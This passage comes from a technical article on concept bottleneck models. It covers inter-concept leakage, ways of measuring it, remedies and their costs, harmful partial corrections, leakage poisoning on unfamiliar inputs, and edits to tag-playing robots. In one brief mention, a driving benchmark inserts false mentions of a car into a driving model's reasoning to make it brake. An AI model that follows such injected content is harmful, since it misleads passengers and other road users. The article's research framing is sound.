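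In inter-concept leakage, the representation of one concept contains more information about another concept than its own true value does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

This would happen if the designer added wet_road to the agent's list without changing how the agent computes red_light. The predicted value of red_light carries half a bit of information about the road, although the true value carries none. A passenger could then set wet_road to 0 and leave red_light at 0.99, and the head would receive contradictory information about the road.

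Both definitions compare the representation with the true concept because real concepts overlap. A bird with black wings probably has dark plumage, so a value for "black wings" should contain some information about "dark plumage", and only information beyond that counts as leakage.

### Measuring leakage

Leakage does not lower a model's accuracy, so ordinary testing won't reveal it. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure it as

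I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the output left once we know the true concepts c, and H(y | ĉ, c) is the uncertainty left once we also know the predicted concepts ĉ. In the driving example, these are 0.5 and 0 bits, so the leakage is 0.5 bits. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the same formula, with hard concepts as c.

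These two uncertainties are unknown for real images, so Makonnen and colleagues estimate them by training two classifiers. One predicts the output from the true concepts alone, and the other also receives the predicted concepts. They use each classifier's average loss as the estimate of the corresponding uncertainty. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct output. The difference between the two average losses is the estimated leakage.

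The estimate of leakage will be too low if the classifier that uses the predicted concepts learns poorly, and too high if the other classifier does. Overconfident classifiers also distort the losses, so the researchers first rescale the classifiers' probabilities.

They tested the method on artificial data in which they controlled how many input features influenced the predicted concepts but not the true ones. When they reduced this number, the estimated leakage fell in nearly every setting, as it should. But the size and stability of the estimate also depended on the type of classifier, the noise, the number of concepts and the amount of data. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for mutual information. The method is therefore better suited to comparing similar models than to measuring how many bits a particular model leaks.

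Imperfect labels can also inflate the leakage measurement. If a predictor judges bone spurs more reliably than the radiologist who labelled them, its estimates may predict the arthritis grade better than the labels do. The formula counts this improvement as leakage, even though it comes from judging bone spurs better. This effect could explain part of the small advantage that sequential training had over the true values in the x-ray experiment.

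*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* uses a simpler check, similar to the digit experiment. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label and starts with the least relevant. One classifier learns to predict the label from the true values of these concepts, and another from their predicted values. If the second classifier is much more accurate, the predicted values are leaking information about the label.

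### What the concept loss leaves out

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the concept loss. This loss is low whenever the true concept can be recovered from its representation, so it pushes the representation to contain all the information about the concept but does not penalise any other information. Even a representation that contained the entire image would have a low loss.

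The researchers measured this extra information by leaving known properties out of the model's list of concepts. One dataset, Shapes3D, contains computer-drawn scenes, and the task was to name the shape of an object. The list left out the colours of the floor and walls and the orientation of the scene. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict these omitted properties, with and without access to the concept representations.

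The plain bottleneck predicted every concept on its list correctly, but its representations also removed 18% of the uncertainty about the floor and wall colours, beyond what the true concepts could explain, and 21% of the uncertainty about the orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. A predictor can therefore retain information that its task does not require.

On MPI3D, a set of pictures of objects on a robot arm, the vectors of concept embedding models removed 43% of the uncertainty about a withheld property. The plain bottleneck removed 28%, and an ordinary network removed 35%.

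The argument is about what the representations contain, and a head may not use all of it. An independently trained head learns only from true values, so it cannot learn that 0.99 means a wet road. This is why Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only way to make bottlenecks work as intended.

### What the remedies cost

Designers can keep the extra information from the head by rounding the concepts, or by adding the penalty that Almudévar and colleagues propose, which pulls each concept's representation towards a fixed target. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a different penalty, which limits how much information the concepts contain about the image.

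The table compares them on the bird photographs, with accuracy measured before any edits. The two papers used different networks and concept lists, so the accuracies are comparable only within a row.

| Remedy | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Response to edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts, joint training (Galliamov and colleagues) | 70.8% | 65.0% | Slow gains at first, high accuracy after many corrections |
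| Fixed targets, weak penalty (Almudévar and colleagues) | 77.6% | 78.3% | Among the best, especially when some concepts stay uncorrected |
| Fixed targets, strong penalty (Almudévar and colleagues) | 77.6% | 73.5% | Larger gains when many concepts are corrected |
| Limited information about the image (Galliamov and colleagues) | 70.8% | 72.6–72.7% | Higher average accuracy over a series of corrections |

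### Rounding the concepts

Rounding turns both 0.80 and 0.99 into 1. The passenger's edit then enters the same value that the predictor would have passed on for any red light, so the edit has no hidden meaning. But rounding also prevents the agent from braking early in the wet.

Lockhart and colleagues demonstrated the benefit and the drawback of rounding on artificial data. In one dataset, the concept had no bearing on the label, so any accuracy above 50% had to come from leakage. Accuracy was 85.6% with soft concepts and 49.5% with hard ones. In another dataset, the concept could not be determined for any example of one class, so the predictor's uncertainty was a good clue to the label, and rounding reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 51.9%.

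As a compromise, they also ran the concept predictor many times with random parts switched off, rounded the result each time and passed on the average. Accuracy stayed at chance on the first dataset and reached 95.2% on the second. On a third, where the concept was only slightly ambiguous, it was 59.5%, compared with 99.5% for ordinary soft concepts. The concept predictors in these tests were trained without any influence from the task, so joint training could still lead them to encode hidden information in the averages.

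The accuracy lost to rounding depends on how much the head relied on the extra information. In Galliamov and colleagues' bird experiments, the jointly trained model lost almost six points with hard concepts. With independent training, the hard model was slightly more accurate than the soft one, at 64.4% against 63.9%.

The drawbacks of preventing leakage are greatest when the concept list is short, which is why Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless and worth keeping. However, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that leakage can meet the proposed conditions for harmlessness and still be harmful.

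Hard concepts can still contain more information than a designer expects. Mahinpei and colleagues repeatedly divided a set of digit images at random and used the side on which each image fell as a concept. With 100 of these meaningless concepts, a head could tell odd digits from even ones with 78% accuracy using hard values and 92% using soft ones. If the hard values are correct, the hard-value result is not leakage in the strict sense, because the true concepts contain the same information. But a long list of yes-or-no answers can still describe an image in ways nobody intended. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that irrelevant hard concepts can pass unintended information to the head.

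A jointly trained predictor could also encode information in its mistakes, for example by predicting a pedestrian whenever the road is wet. These mistakes would lower its concept accuracy, so a designer would be more likely to notice them.

### Pulling each value to a fixed target

The penalty of Almudévar and colleagues supplies the term that the concept loss lacks. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. The penalty grows with the squared distance between the representation and its target. The full loss is

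task loss + β × concept loss + γ × penalty

where β and γ are weights. If the driving agent's bottleneck contained logits, a red light would have the value 1.4 on a dry road (a probability of 0.80) and 4.6 on a wet one (0.99). Each is 1.6 away from the target of 3, so the penalty pulls them towards each other. The model also adds random noise to the values, which makes it hard for the head to read any small difference that remains. An edit enters the target itself, so it puts the head in the same position as an ordinary red light would.

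On the computer-drawn scenes, the strongest penalty removed all measurable information about the withheld colours, but it also reduced accuracy at naming the shape from 100% to 30%. The researchers do not regard this drop as a defect, because the listed concepts contain little information about the shape and the earlier accuracy depended on leakage.

The weakest penalty reduced the measured leakage from 18% to 2.5% and left accuracy at 100%. But a head that received only the listed concepts would have been about 30% accurate, so information about the shape must still have been leaking. The measure missed it because it covered only the colours of the floor and walls, and a low score for those properties does not rule out leakage of others.

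The penalty removed much less leakage from photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, even the strongest version reduced measured leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%. On the birds, leakage fell from 3.8% to 2.4%.

Edits nonetheless worked better with the penalty on both of these datasets. Correcting several concepts sometimes increased the plain bottleneck's error, while the models with weak and medium penalties generally had the lowest error. On animal photographs, where little information leaked in any model, all the methods responded to edits almost equally well. This suggests that leakage makes edits less effective.

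The CIFAR-10 result complicates this explanation, because edits improved there even though the measured leakage barely changed. The values used in the edits may also have contributed. Under the percentile rule, edits to the plain bottleneck set a concept to an unusually extreme value, whereas edits to the penalised model set it to a target around which that model's values cluster. The penalised model's head has therefore been trained on many similar inputs.

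### Limiting information about the image

Galliamov and colleagues penalise I(X; C), all the information that the concept values C contain about the image X. Other terms in the loss reward the model for predicting the concepts and the label. They aim to keep the information needed for these predictions and discard the rest.

This penalty is less selective than a fixed target. Whether a light is red is information about the image, so the penalty discourages the legitimate content of red_light as well as the hidden content. The concept loss protects the legitimate content, but the task loss also protects the wet-road code, because the code helps the agent brake. The penalty is therefore probably best at removing information that the task doesn't need.

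The researchers tested two versions of the penalty, which estimate the information in different ways. Accuracy rose on birds and also on aPY, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, where it went from 79.7% to 85.0% with one version and 86.0% with the other. It hardly changed on the 50 animal classes. On the birds, the penalty also lowered a leakage score, based on how much the concept representations reveal about other concepts, from 4.7 to 2.0. These figures are for jointly trained soft concepts. With independently trained hard concepts, the fall in the score was within the variation between runs.

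Edits also seem to have worked better with the penalty. On the animals, accuracy averaged over a series of corrections was about 92% with the penalty and 84.8% without it. The average on the birds was also higher with the penalty, at about 65% compared with 54.4%, but this result is harder to interpret. The penalised models had scored almost 73% before any corrections, and an average below that does not fit the paper's description of accuracy rising with each correction.

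It is also unclear whether the penalty works as designed. Galliamov and colleagues tried six penalty strengths and found no clear pattern in the results. They estimated that the plain bottleneck's concepts sometimes contained less information about the image than the penalised model's, which is the opposite of what the penalty should produce. They attribute this to the plain bottleneck discarding useful information along with the rest. But the penalised models also needed changes to the way they compute concepts, and these could account for some of the improvement. A designer could reasonably try the penalty for its effect on accuracy, but would still have to test whether editing red_light also changes the information about the road that the head uses.

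## When correcting some concepts makes predictions worse

An edit can replace a wrong concept value with the true one and still make the answer worse, even in a model without any leakage. Suppose a driving agent has two concepts, red_light and officer_waving, where officer_waving means that a police officer is waving traffic through. Both are hard concepts, so each value is 0 or 1. The decision head computes the score

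red_light − officer_waving

and the agent brakes if the score is above 0.5. This is the right rule for the crossing, because an officer's signal overrides the light.

Suppose that at dusk the light is red and an officer is waving the cars through. The true values of red_light and officer_waving are both 1, so the correct score is 0 and the agent should drive on. The concept predictor outputs 0 for both. The two mistakes cancel, so the score is still 0 and the agent drives on. A passenger then notices the red light and sets red_light to 1, which raises the score to 1 and makes the agent brake. The score returns to 0 only when the passenger also sets officer_waving to 1.

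The head applies exactly the right rule, so it isn't the cause. The same thing can happen when two concepts both raise or both lower the score, if the predictor reports one that is absent and misses the other, which is present.

Such an edit does harm on average if the mistakes coincide often enough. Suppose red_light is wrong in 10% of frames. In 8% of all frames, officer_waving is also wrong in the same direction, and it is never wrong otherwise. Before any edit, the score is wrong only in the 2% of frames where red_light is the only mistake. Correcting red_light fixes those frames but makes the score wrong in the other 8%, where the two mistakes had cancelled out, so the score is wrong four times as often. More generally, if the two concepts are never wrong in opposite directions, correcting red_light alone raises the average squared error whenever more than half of its mistakes coincide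 with a mistake in officer_waving. This is plausible because a dark or blurred image can spoil several estimates at once.

If the concept set is complete, a head with the right rule always gives a correct answer once every concept is correct. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) built heads by searching for a formula that fits the data. On pictures of a pendulum, the search recovered the true rule for its horizontal position, 8 × sin(θ) + 10, where θ is the angle. The error fell to zero as the oracle corrected all the concepts. Most tasks have no such formula, and few people will correct every concept.

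### Measuring the harm

Verghese and colleagues define edit harm by comparing average losses. If R(S) is a model's average loss after an oracle has corrected the set of concepts S, the harm from correcting S is

harm(S) = R(S) − R(no edits)

A positive value means the corrections made the model worse on average. In the officer example, with squared error as the loss, correcting only red_light gives a harm of 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. Correcting both concepts gives 0 − 0.02 = −0.02, which is an improvement. Final harm is the harm from correcting every concept on the list, and partial harm is the harm from correcting only some of them. If the model has a residual channel, the corrections leave that channel's numbers unchanged.

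Harm from partial correction matters more in practice. Bogani and colleagues found that people changed no more than a third of the wrong concepts, so an editor will usually be working with a partly corrected model.

The usual way of reporting edits can miss the harm done by some of them. Researchers tend to plot accuracy against the number of corrected concepts, as Galliamov and colleagues do, which gives one value for each number of corrections. If the oracle picks the concepts at random, as theirs did, that value can hide the effect of harmful choices among helpful ones. Choosing the concepts more carefully does not guarantee that harm is avoided. Almudévar and colleagues saw error rise in plain bottlenecks both when they picked the concepts at random and when they started with the least certain ones.

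### The case for harmless leakage

Removing leaked information would prevent some harmful edits, but Espinosa Zarlenga argued in June 2026 that some of it should stay. Most concept sets are incomplete, and few people will accept a large loss of accuracy to get a model they can edit. The head therefore needs the missing information, and the practical problem is how to supply it without spoiling the edits.

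Espinosa Zarlenga proposes two conditions for harmless leakage. They treat the representation of each concept as having a part that an edit overwrites, C̄ᵢ, and a residual part that the edit leaves alone, Rᵢ. All the residual parts together are R. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

This means that the residual contains everything in the input X that helps to predict the output Y and that the true concepts C leave out. The second condition, localisation, is

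I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Here Ĉ₋ᵢ denotes the representations of all the other concepts and C₋ᵢ their true values. The left side is what the editable part of a concept adds to everything else in the bottleneck. It should equal what the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

An agent with a red_light concept but none for wet roads could meet both conditions by storing the state of the road in a separate residual number. A passenger could then correct red_light without changing the information about the road that the head receives. If the agent instead marks wet roads by outputting 0.99 rather than 0.80 for red_light, every edit to red_light erases that information.

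To get models of the harmless sort, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, the same one that Marcou and colleagues used:

task loss + λ × concept loss + μ × (task loss with every concept set to its true value)

The weight μ sets how much the new term counts. If μ is very large, the head effectively trains only on true concept values, as in independent training, except that it also receives a residual channel.

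The new term encourages sufficiency for a simple reason. With the true concepts supplied, the lowest average loss that a head can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the output:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training cannot change H(Y | C), which depends only on the concept list and the task. It can lower the loss only by putting more useful information into the residual. The proof assumes that the head is flexible enough to use this information and that edits do not change the residual. The loss does not directly enforce localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga conjectures that it follows anyway, because neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution that works. If the head reads red_light from the number that edits overwrite, it does not need a second copy in the residual.

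### Evidence from the bird photographs

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on the bird photographs with 22 of the 112 concepts. One model had 500 residual numbers beside the 22 concepts. Like Marcou and colleagues' similar model, it responded well to edits only when its training included the new loss term. With that term, it was right on 73.3% of images before any edits, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained strict bottleneck. After several corrections, it was also more accurate than the strict bottleneck was with all 22 concepts corrected. Its concept estimates were about as good, ranking an image with a concept above one without it 93.7% of the time, compared with 93.9% for the strict bottleneck.

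The experiment also compared how the two heads use concepts. Both heads are weighted sums, so Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each bird species. The two models shared 4.3 of the five on average, although the leaky model had 522 inputs to choose from. Two strict bottlenecks trained from different starting points shared 4.5. When the leaky model was trained without the new loss term, the two models shared only 2.0.

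This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts in much the same way, but weaker evidence that a person can understand its decisions. The 500 small weights can add up to a large effect, and they must do so here because the residual numbers account for most of the 26-point difference in accuracy.

Another result shows how strongly the loss term ties concepts to particular units. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no concept loss, picked 22 of its internal units, and edited them during training as if they were concepts. The network learned to respond to the edits, and the units came to predict the concepts they stood for, ranking about 81% of pairs correctly. Training used the true concept values only to make the edits.

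Leakage seems to interfere with edits because the concept set is incomplete. When Espinosa Zarlenga trained the same kinds of model with all 112 bird concepts, every model became more accurate as the oracle corrected its concepts, even the kinds that had not responded to corrections with only 22 concepts. Some still improved much less than the strict bottleneck.

One result in the same paper points to a problem with partial edits. On the animal photographs, with only nine of the 85 concepts, a jointly trained bottleneck without a residual channel beat the independently trained one before any edits. The jointly trained model also had the new loss term, but its accuracy initially fell as the oracle corrected concepts. The concept values themselves contained the leaked information, so each correction erased some of it.

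The paper also concedes that its two conditions are not enough to make a model respond well to edits, because they only describe the head's input, and the effect of an edit also depends on how the head uses that input.

### A model that meets the conditions and still does harm

In October 2026 Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, formalised this concession by proving that a model can meet localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as one likes, and still have any amount of edit harm. Their proof constructs such a model, and the driving agent is the easiest example to follow.

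The agent must output a caution score, and the correct score is

red_light + 3 × wet_road

The quantities red_light and wet_road are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The concept list contains only red_light, which the predictor gets wrong with a small probability p. The agent also has one residual number, meant to make up for the missing concept, wet_road. This number is 0 when wet_road equals the *predicted* red_light and 1 when the two differ.

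The head can decode wet_road by taking the predicted value of red_light if the residual number is 0 and the opposite value if it is 1. Before any edit, this always gives the correct value of wet_road, even when the prediction for red_light is wrong, because the residual number came from that same prediction.

Now suppose the light is red and the road is dry, so the correct score is 1, but the predictor misses the light. A passenger then corrects red_light.

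| | red_light | Residual number | wet_road according to the head | Caution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | | 0 | 1 |
| Before the edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the edit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The score was too low by 1, and after the correction it is too high by 3. The residual number still encodes "same as red_light", but red_light has changed, so the head now computes the score as if the road were wet. The edit fixes the error about the light but introduces one about the road, which counts three times as much.

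This happens every time the passenger corrects a real mistake. The average squared error rises from p to 9p, or from 0.05 to 0.45 if the predictor is wrong 5% of the time. If wet_road has a weight of b instead of 3, the error rises from p to b²p. Verghese and colleagues can make the harm exceed any limit by choosing a large enough b.

We can now check the two conditions. Once the true value of red_light is known, the input still holds 1 bit of useful information, which is the state of the road. Someone who knew the true red_light and the residual could work out the state of the road except when the predictor had made a mistake. The residual is therefore not quite sufficient. It falls short by 0.29 bits when p is 5% and 0.08 bits when p is 1%, and the gap shrinks towards zero as p does.

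Both sides of the formula equal 1 bit, so localisation holds exactly. However, the formula compares only amounts of information. Given the residual number, the predicted red_light fully determines what the head needs to know about the road, and few people would describe that as each concept's information staying in its own place.

The harm grows without limit only because the caution score itself does. As a share of the correct score's variance, the harm is always below 4p, where p is the predictor's error rate. For a predictor that is wrong 5% of the time, that limit is 20%. This relative harm shrinks as the model comes closer to meeting the sufficiency condition. However, the passenger, who intervenes only when the predictor is wrong, still makes the score worse each time.

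The theorem also doesn't rule out the proposed loss term. With every concept corrected, this model has an average squared error of 9p. Training on that state would penalise the error heavily, and the model could reduce it to zero by storing wet_road itself in the residual number. The theorem shows that a designer cannot conclude that leakage is harmless by checking the two conditions. Experiments are needed to determine whether the loss term is enough in practice.

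### A penalty on each harmful step

The loss term trains the model on the state where every concept is correct. With 50 concepts, there are 2⁵⁰ possible sets of corrections, and the term covers only one of them. When only some concepts are corrected, the head can receive combinations of concept values and residual numbers that did not appear in training.

Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second term, which penalises single steps. For a set S of corrected concepts and one further concept i, the penalty is

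max(0, loss after also correcting i − loss with only S corrected)

The penalty is zero if the extra correction helps or makes no difference. In the police officer example, correcting red_light first raises the squared error from 0 to 1, so that step has a penalty of 1. Correcting officer_waving next lowers the error again, so that step has no penalty. If no possible step raised the error on average, no partial edit could do harm on average.

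Computing the penalty for every step is impossible with a long list of concepts, so training samples five steps for each batch of images. It randomly picks how many concepts are already correct, which ones they are, and which one to correct next. The penalty can change the head and the residual channel but not the concept predictor. Without this restriction, training might reduce the penalty by making the concept estimates worse, and the estimates did get worse in tests on artificial data.

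A strict bottleneck with hard concepts can do little to satisfy such a penalty. In the officer example, the half-corrected input (1, 0) is identical to the input for an ordinary red light with no officer present, where braking is right. The head cannot treat the two cases differently without other information that distinguishes them. A residual channel could provide it, for instance by indicating that the scene is dark and that officer_waving is unreliable.

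The researchers first trained 10,500 small models on artificial data, each with five known concepts and between two and 15 hidden ones. Five concepts can be corrected in only 120 orders, so the researchers tried every order. Without either of the new loss terms, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. Training on the fully corrected state removed the final harm on average but left partial harm. Adding the step penalty cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. The step penalty by itself was less effective against final harm. Giving the hidden concepts more influence over the answer increased the final harm and the share of harmful orders, but not the largest partial harm.

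### Eighty concept lists for the same birds

Verghese and colleagues returned to the bird photographs for a test on real images, this time using all 312 attributes and the labels for each individual photograph. They drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts each, chosen to range from more to less complete. They judged completeness by how well a simple classifier could name the species from the true values of the concepts on each list. By this rough measure, even the best list left about 60% of the uncertainty about the species unresolved, and the worst left 86%.

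They trained three models for each list, all with 32 residual numbers. One was trained with neither new loss term, one with only the term for the fully corrected state, and one with both. An oracle then corrected the 50 concepts one at a time, in the same 512 random orders for every model.

Without the new terms, correcting all 50 concepts made the models worse, with a mean final harm of 0.0198. Training on the fully corrected state reduced the mean final harm to −0.0019, slightly better than making no edits, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through at least one harmful state. The step penalty lowered that share to 51.4% and reduced the largest partial harm, averaged over the lists, from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

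None of this lowered accuracy much. Before edits, models with neither term were right on 77.9% of images, those with the first term on 78.2%, and those with both on 78.1%. The concept estimates got somewhat worse, with mean squared errors of 0.141, 0.156 and 0.146 respectively. As in the artificial data, harm was greater when the lists were less complete, and here the largest partial harm was greater too.

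The remaining harms are very small. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct species, so a rise of 0.0054 lowers a probability of 0.700 to about 0.696, and a rise of 0.0004 hardly changes it. Even the original final harm of 0.0198 would lower the same probability only to 0.686.

The shares of 91.2% and 51.4% look alarming because the researchers counted an order as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001 in any of its 49 intermediate states. The fall in the largest harm is therefore more informative than the fall in the number of harmful orders. However, the losses are averaged over all the test images, and individual predictions may have changed much more.

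The benefits were just as small. In the models trained on the fully corrected state, an oracle that supplied all 50 true values improved the average loss by only 0.0019, which would raise a probability from 0.700 to 0.701. That gain is too small to justify checking 50 attributes of a bird. Noisy labels may be part of the reason, since some of the oracle's "corrections" will have replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one.

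Low edit harm is therefore not enough to recommend a model, because a head that ignores its concepts has none. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) describes a test for this that enters wrong concept values as well as right ones. If a model relies on its concepts, its predictions should improve with the right values and get worse with the wrong ones. In the paper's experiments, both effects were larger in models that kept the evidence for each concept together in the matching part of the network than in models that could bypass their concepts.

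The bird experiment also doesn't show how much harm an actual editor would do. It corrects concepts in random order, whereas people might use rules to choose them. It also corrects attributes one at a time, so a bird may temporarily be labelled with two wing colours or none. Verghese and colleagues note that some partial harm may come from such implausible combinations, which can cause a head to make errors even when the concept set is complete. Correcting related attributes as a group, as Koh and colleagues did, would avoid many of these combinations.

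### Unfamiliar inputs

So far the test images have resembled the training images. A person is most likely to step in when the images look different, for example when snow covers the road and the agent misreads the scene. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found that leakage can be especially damaging in such cases.

In one experiment, researchers added black and white specks to photographs and then let an oracle correct the concepts. Once the oracle had corrected every concept, a plain bottleneck was equally accurate on clean and speckled images. Each edit enters a fixed value, so nothing from the speckled image reaches the head after all the concepts are corrected. Concept embedding models remained much less accurate on the speckled images than on the clean ones, even with every concept correct. An edit chooses between the vectors for "present"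 and "absent", but both are computed from the speckled image and can differ from any the head was trained on. A residual channel has the same weakness because edits don't change it.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this effect leakage poisoning. They propose a minimum standard for edits on any kind of input. After a person corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that receives only those corrected values. If it is less accurate, using the corrected values without the image would give better predictions.

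The standard conflicts with the argument that leakage can be harmless. When the concept set is incomplete, the head still needs information from the image after an edit, but that information may be wrong if the image is unfamiliar. The two conditions for harmless leakage don't rule this out, because they describe averages over familiar data. Espinosa Zarlenga's June paper lists unfamiliar inputs among the legitimate safety concerns about leakage but does not try to answer them.

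The 2025 paper offers a compromise, a model called MixCEM that reduces the leaked information when the concept predictor is unsure. For each concept, the vector for "present" is

fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) × image-dependent vector

The vector for "absent" has the same form. H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of the predicted probability p. When p is 0.5, H(p) is 1, so the image-dependent part disappears and an edit inserts a fixed vector, as in a plain bottleneck. When p is 0.9, H(p) is about 0.47, so 53% of the image-dependent part remains. Predictions tend to be less certain on speckled images, so the vectors carry less information from those images.

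Training also randomly switches off the image-dependent parts and adds a term for the task loss when the head uses only the true concepts and fixed vectors. The head therefore learns to work without the leaked information.

On clean images, MixCEM was within about two percentage points of the most accurate concept model on most of the six tasks. After concepts were corrected on speckled animal photographs with nine concepts, it was up to about 48% more accurate than ordinary concept embedding models. It generally met the minimum standard, except on CIFAR-10 and briefly on a set of faces, where the concept labels were unreliable. It also did better when the backgrounds of the bird photographs no longer matched the species as they had during training. When the concept list was incomplete and every concept on it was corrected, MixCEM led a concept embedding model trained specifically for edits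 by more than ten points.

Noise still greatly reduces MixCEM's accuracy. With a quarter of the bird concepts and specks on 5% of the pixels, its accuracy before edits was 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for a concept embedding model. Both had scored above 74% on clean images. When the concept list was incomplete, corrections did not always restore clean-image accuracy, because the noisy image no longer supplied the information missing from the list. People also cannot correct a concept if the image is too poor for them to recognise it. The safeguard works only if the predictor becomes less certain on unfamiliar images. If it is confidently wrong, the misleading information gets through and the person gets no warning that a correction is needed.

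## Correcting robots that play tag

An agent's actions change what it observes next, whereas a radiologist who corrects a classifier's reading of one x-ray doesn't change the next x-ray. Suppose the driving agent makes ten decisions a second and misses a red light. A passenger sets red_light to 1, and the agent brakes for a tenth of a second. Then a new frame arrives, the concept predictor outputs 0.1 again, and the agent stops braking. If the car needs three seconds to stop, the passenger must make the edit 30 times.

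The value of an edit also depends on what happens after it. Correcting red_light before the crossing stops the car at the line, but making the same correction two seconds later may stop it in the path of other traffic. Experiments on agents therefore measure how edits affect the return, or a simpler result such as the share of games won.

A concept predictor has many chances to make a mistake in a long episode. If it misreads a concept in 10% of steps, independently, the chance of at least one misreading in 50 steps is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Real mistakes are rarely independent because successive observations look alike, so a predictor that misses the light in one frame will probably miss it in the next. A person is more likely to notice a mistake that lasts, but it affects every decision until someone corrects it.

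*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that an agent's actions affect what it sees later, which violates the usual assumption in statistical learning that examples come independently from one fixed source. An edit can therefore lead an agent into situations it never reached in training, where its other concept estimates may be worse.

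The effects of repeated edits can also add up. *VLADriveBench* (2026) inserted mentions of a car that was not there into the written reasoning of a driving model in a simulator. Insertions meant to make the model brake had a large effect at each step, and after 5.9 seconds the vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less than without them, a difference of about a third of the route.

*Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting* (2026) describes a video model that predicts the next moment from the named concepts themselves, so an edit carries over into later steps. How long an edit lasts also seems to matter in video classifiers. *Concepts in Motion* (2025) found that deleting influential concepts at single moments changed fewer predictions than deleting them throughout the video, although deleting them throughout is also a bigger change. The robots in the next experiment estimate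 their concepts afresh at every step, so their corrector has to keep making edits.

### The game and its concepts

Zabounidis and colleagues tested edits on robots that play a form of tag. One team tries to reach a goal, and a team of the same size defends it. A robot can tag a nearby opponent in front of it, which removes the opponent from play. The attackers win if any of them reaches the goal. The defenders win if they tag every attacker or time runs out.

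Only the defenders learn. The attackers follow one of three scripts, picked at random for each game: approach along the left side, approach along the right side, or move randomly. Each defender receives every robot's position, velocity, orientation and whether it is still in play. A defender can accelerate forwards or backwards, turn left or right, or tag.

The researchers chose five concepts by hand, a job that Raman and colleagues try to automate:

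- Range records, for each opponent, whether it is close enough to tag and within 36 degrees of straight ahead.
- Strategy is the script that the attackers are following.
- Target is the opponent that the defender should pursue.
- Orientation is the angle to each opponent.
- Position, despite its name, is the distance to each opponent.

Target is an unusual concept because its true value is set by a rule rather than by a fact about the world. The rule sets Target to the nearest attacker at the start and changes it only after someone has tagged that attacker. This stops a defender from switching back and forth between two attackers at similar distances. Overwriting Target is therefore more like giving an order than correcting a misperception.

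Training optimizes reward and concept loss together. The concept loss uses squared error for the two continuous concepts and focal loss for the other three. Focal loss is a variant of the usual classification loss designed for rare categories.

The weight on the concept loss was 10 in this experiment. In the games of *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, agents trained with weights up to 0.5 earned as much reward as agents without concepts, but weights of 5 or more reduced the reward to zero in all but the simplest setting. A suitable weight depends on the size of the rewards and losses, so it must be chosen separately for each game.

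The tag policy has a memory of earlier steps, but edits don't change this memory because it comes before the concept layer. An edit can therefore improve the next concept estimates only by changing the robot's behaviour, which changes its view.

### Keeping concepts out of the residual channel

The researchers trained two kinds of policy with concepts. One has all five concepts and no residual channel, and its bottleneck holds 13 numbers when there are two robots on each side. The other has only Range, Strategy and Target, which take up nine numbers, and a residual channel of 23 more. Angles and distances can reach the second policy's decision head only through the residual channel or hidden in the values of its three concepts.

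To stop the residual channel from duplicating the concepts, the network "whitens" the two together. For a batch of examples X, it computes

X′ = D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ (X − μ)

μ is the average of the batch, D contains the directions along which the values vary without correlation, and Λ contains the variance along each direction. The formula subtracts the average, rescales every direction to the same variance and rotates the result back, so that no two numbers in the bottleneck are correlated. In practice the network approximates this in two rounds of calculation, because more rounds tend to disturb training.

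Even perfect whitening can leave information about a concept in the residual, because uncorrelated quantities can still share a lot of information, as Mahinpei and colleagues point out. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be on the left (−1), straight ahead (0) or on the right (1), and a residual number is 0 when the opponent is ahead and 1 otherwise. The position and the residual number are uncorrelated, but the residual number always reveals whether the opponent is ahead. If an operator changes the concept from "left" to "ahead", the residual number will still indicate that the opponent is off to one side.

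In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, a follow-up on image classifiers, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) found this weakness in practice. They replaced the concepts of each bird photograph with those of another photograph picked at random. A strict bottleneck, which predicts from the concepts alone, was then right only 2% of the time, as it should be. A model with a whitened residual channel was still right 60% of the time, so the channel must have contained much of the information the concepts were supposed to supply. Penalising an estimate of the mutual information between the channel and the concepts reduced the model's accuracy to 19%.

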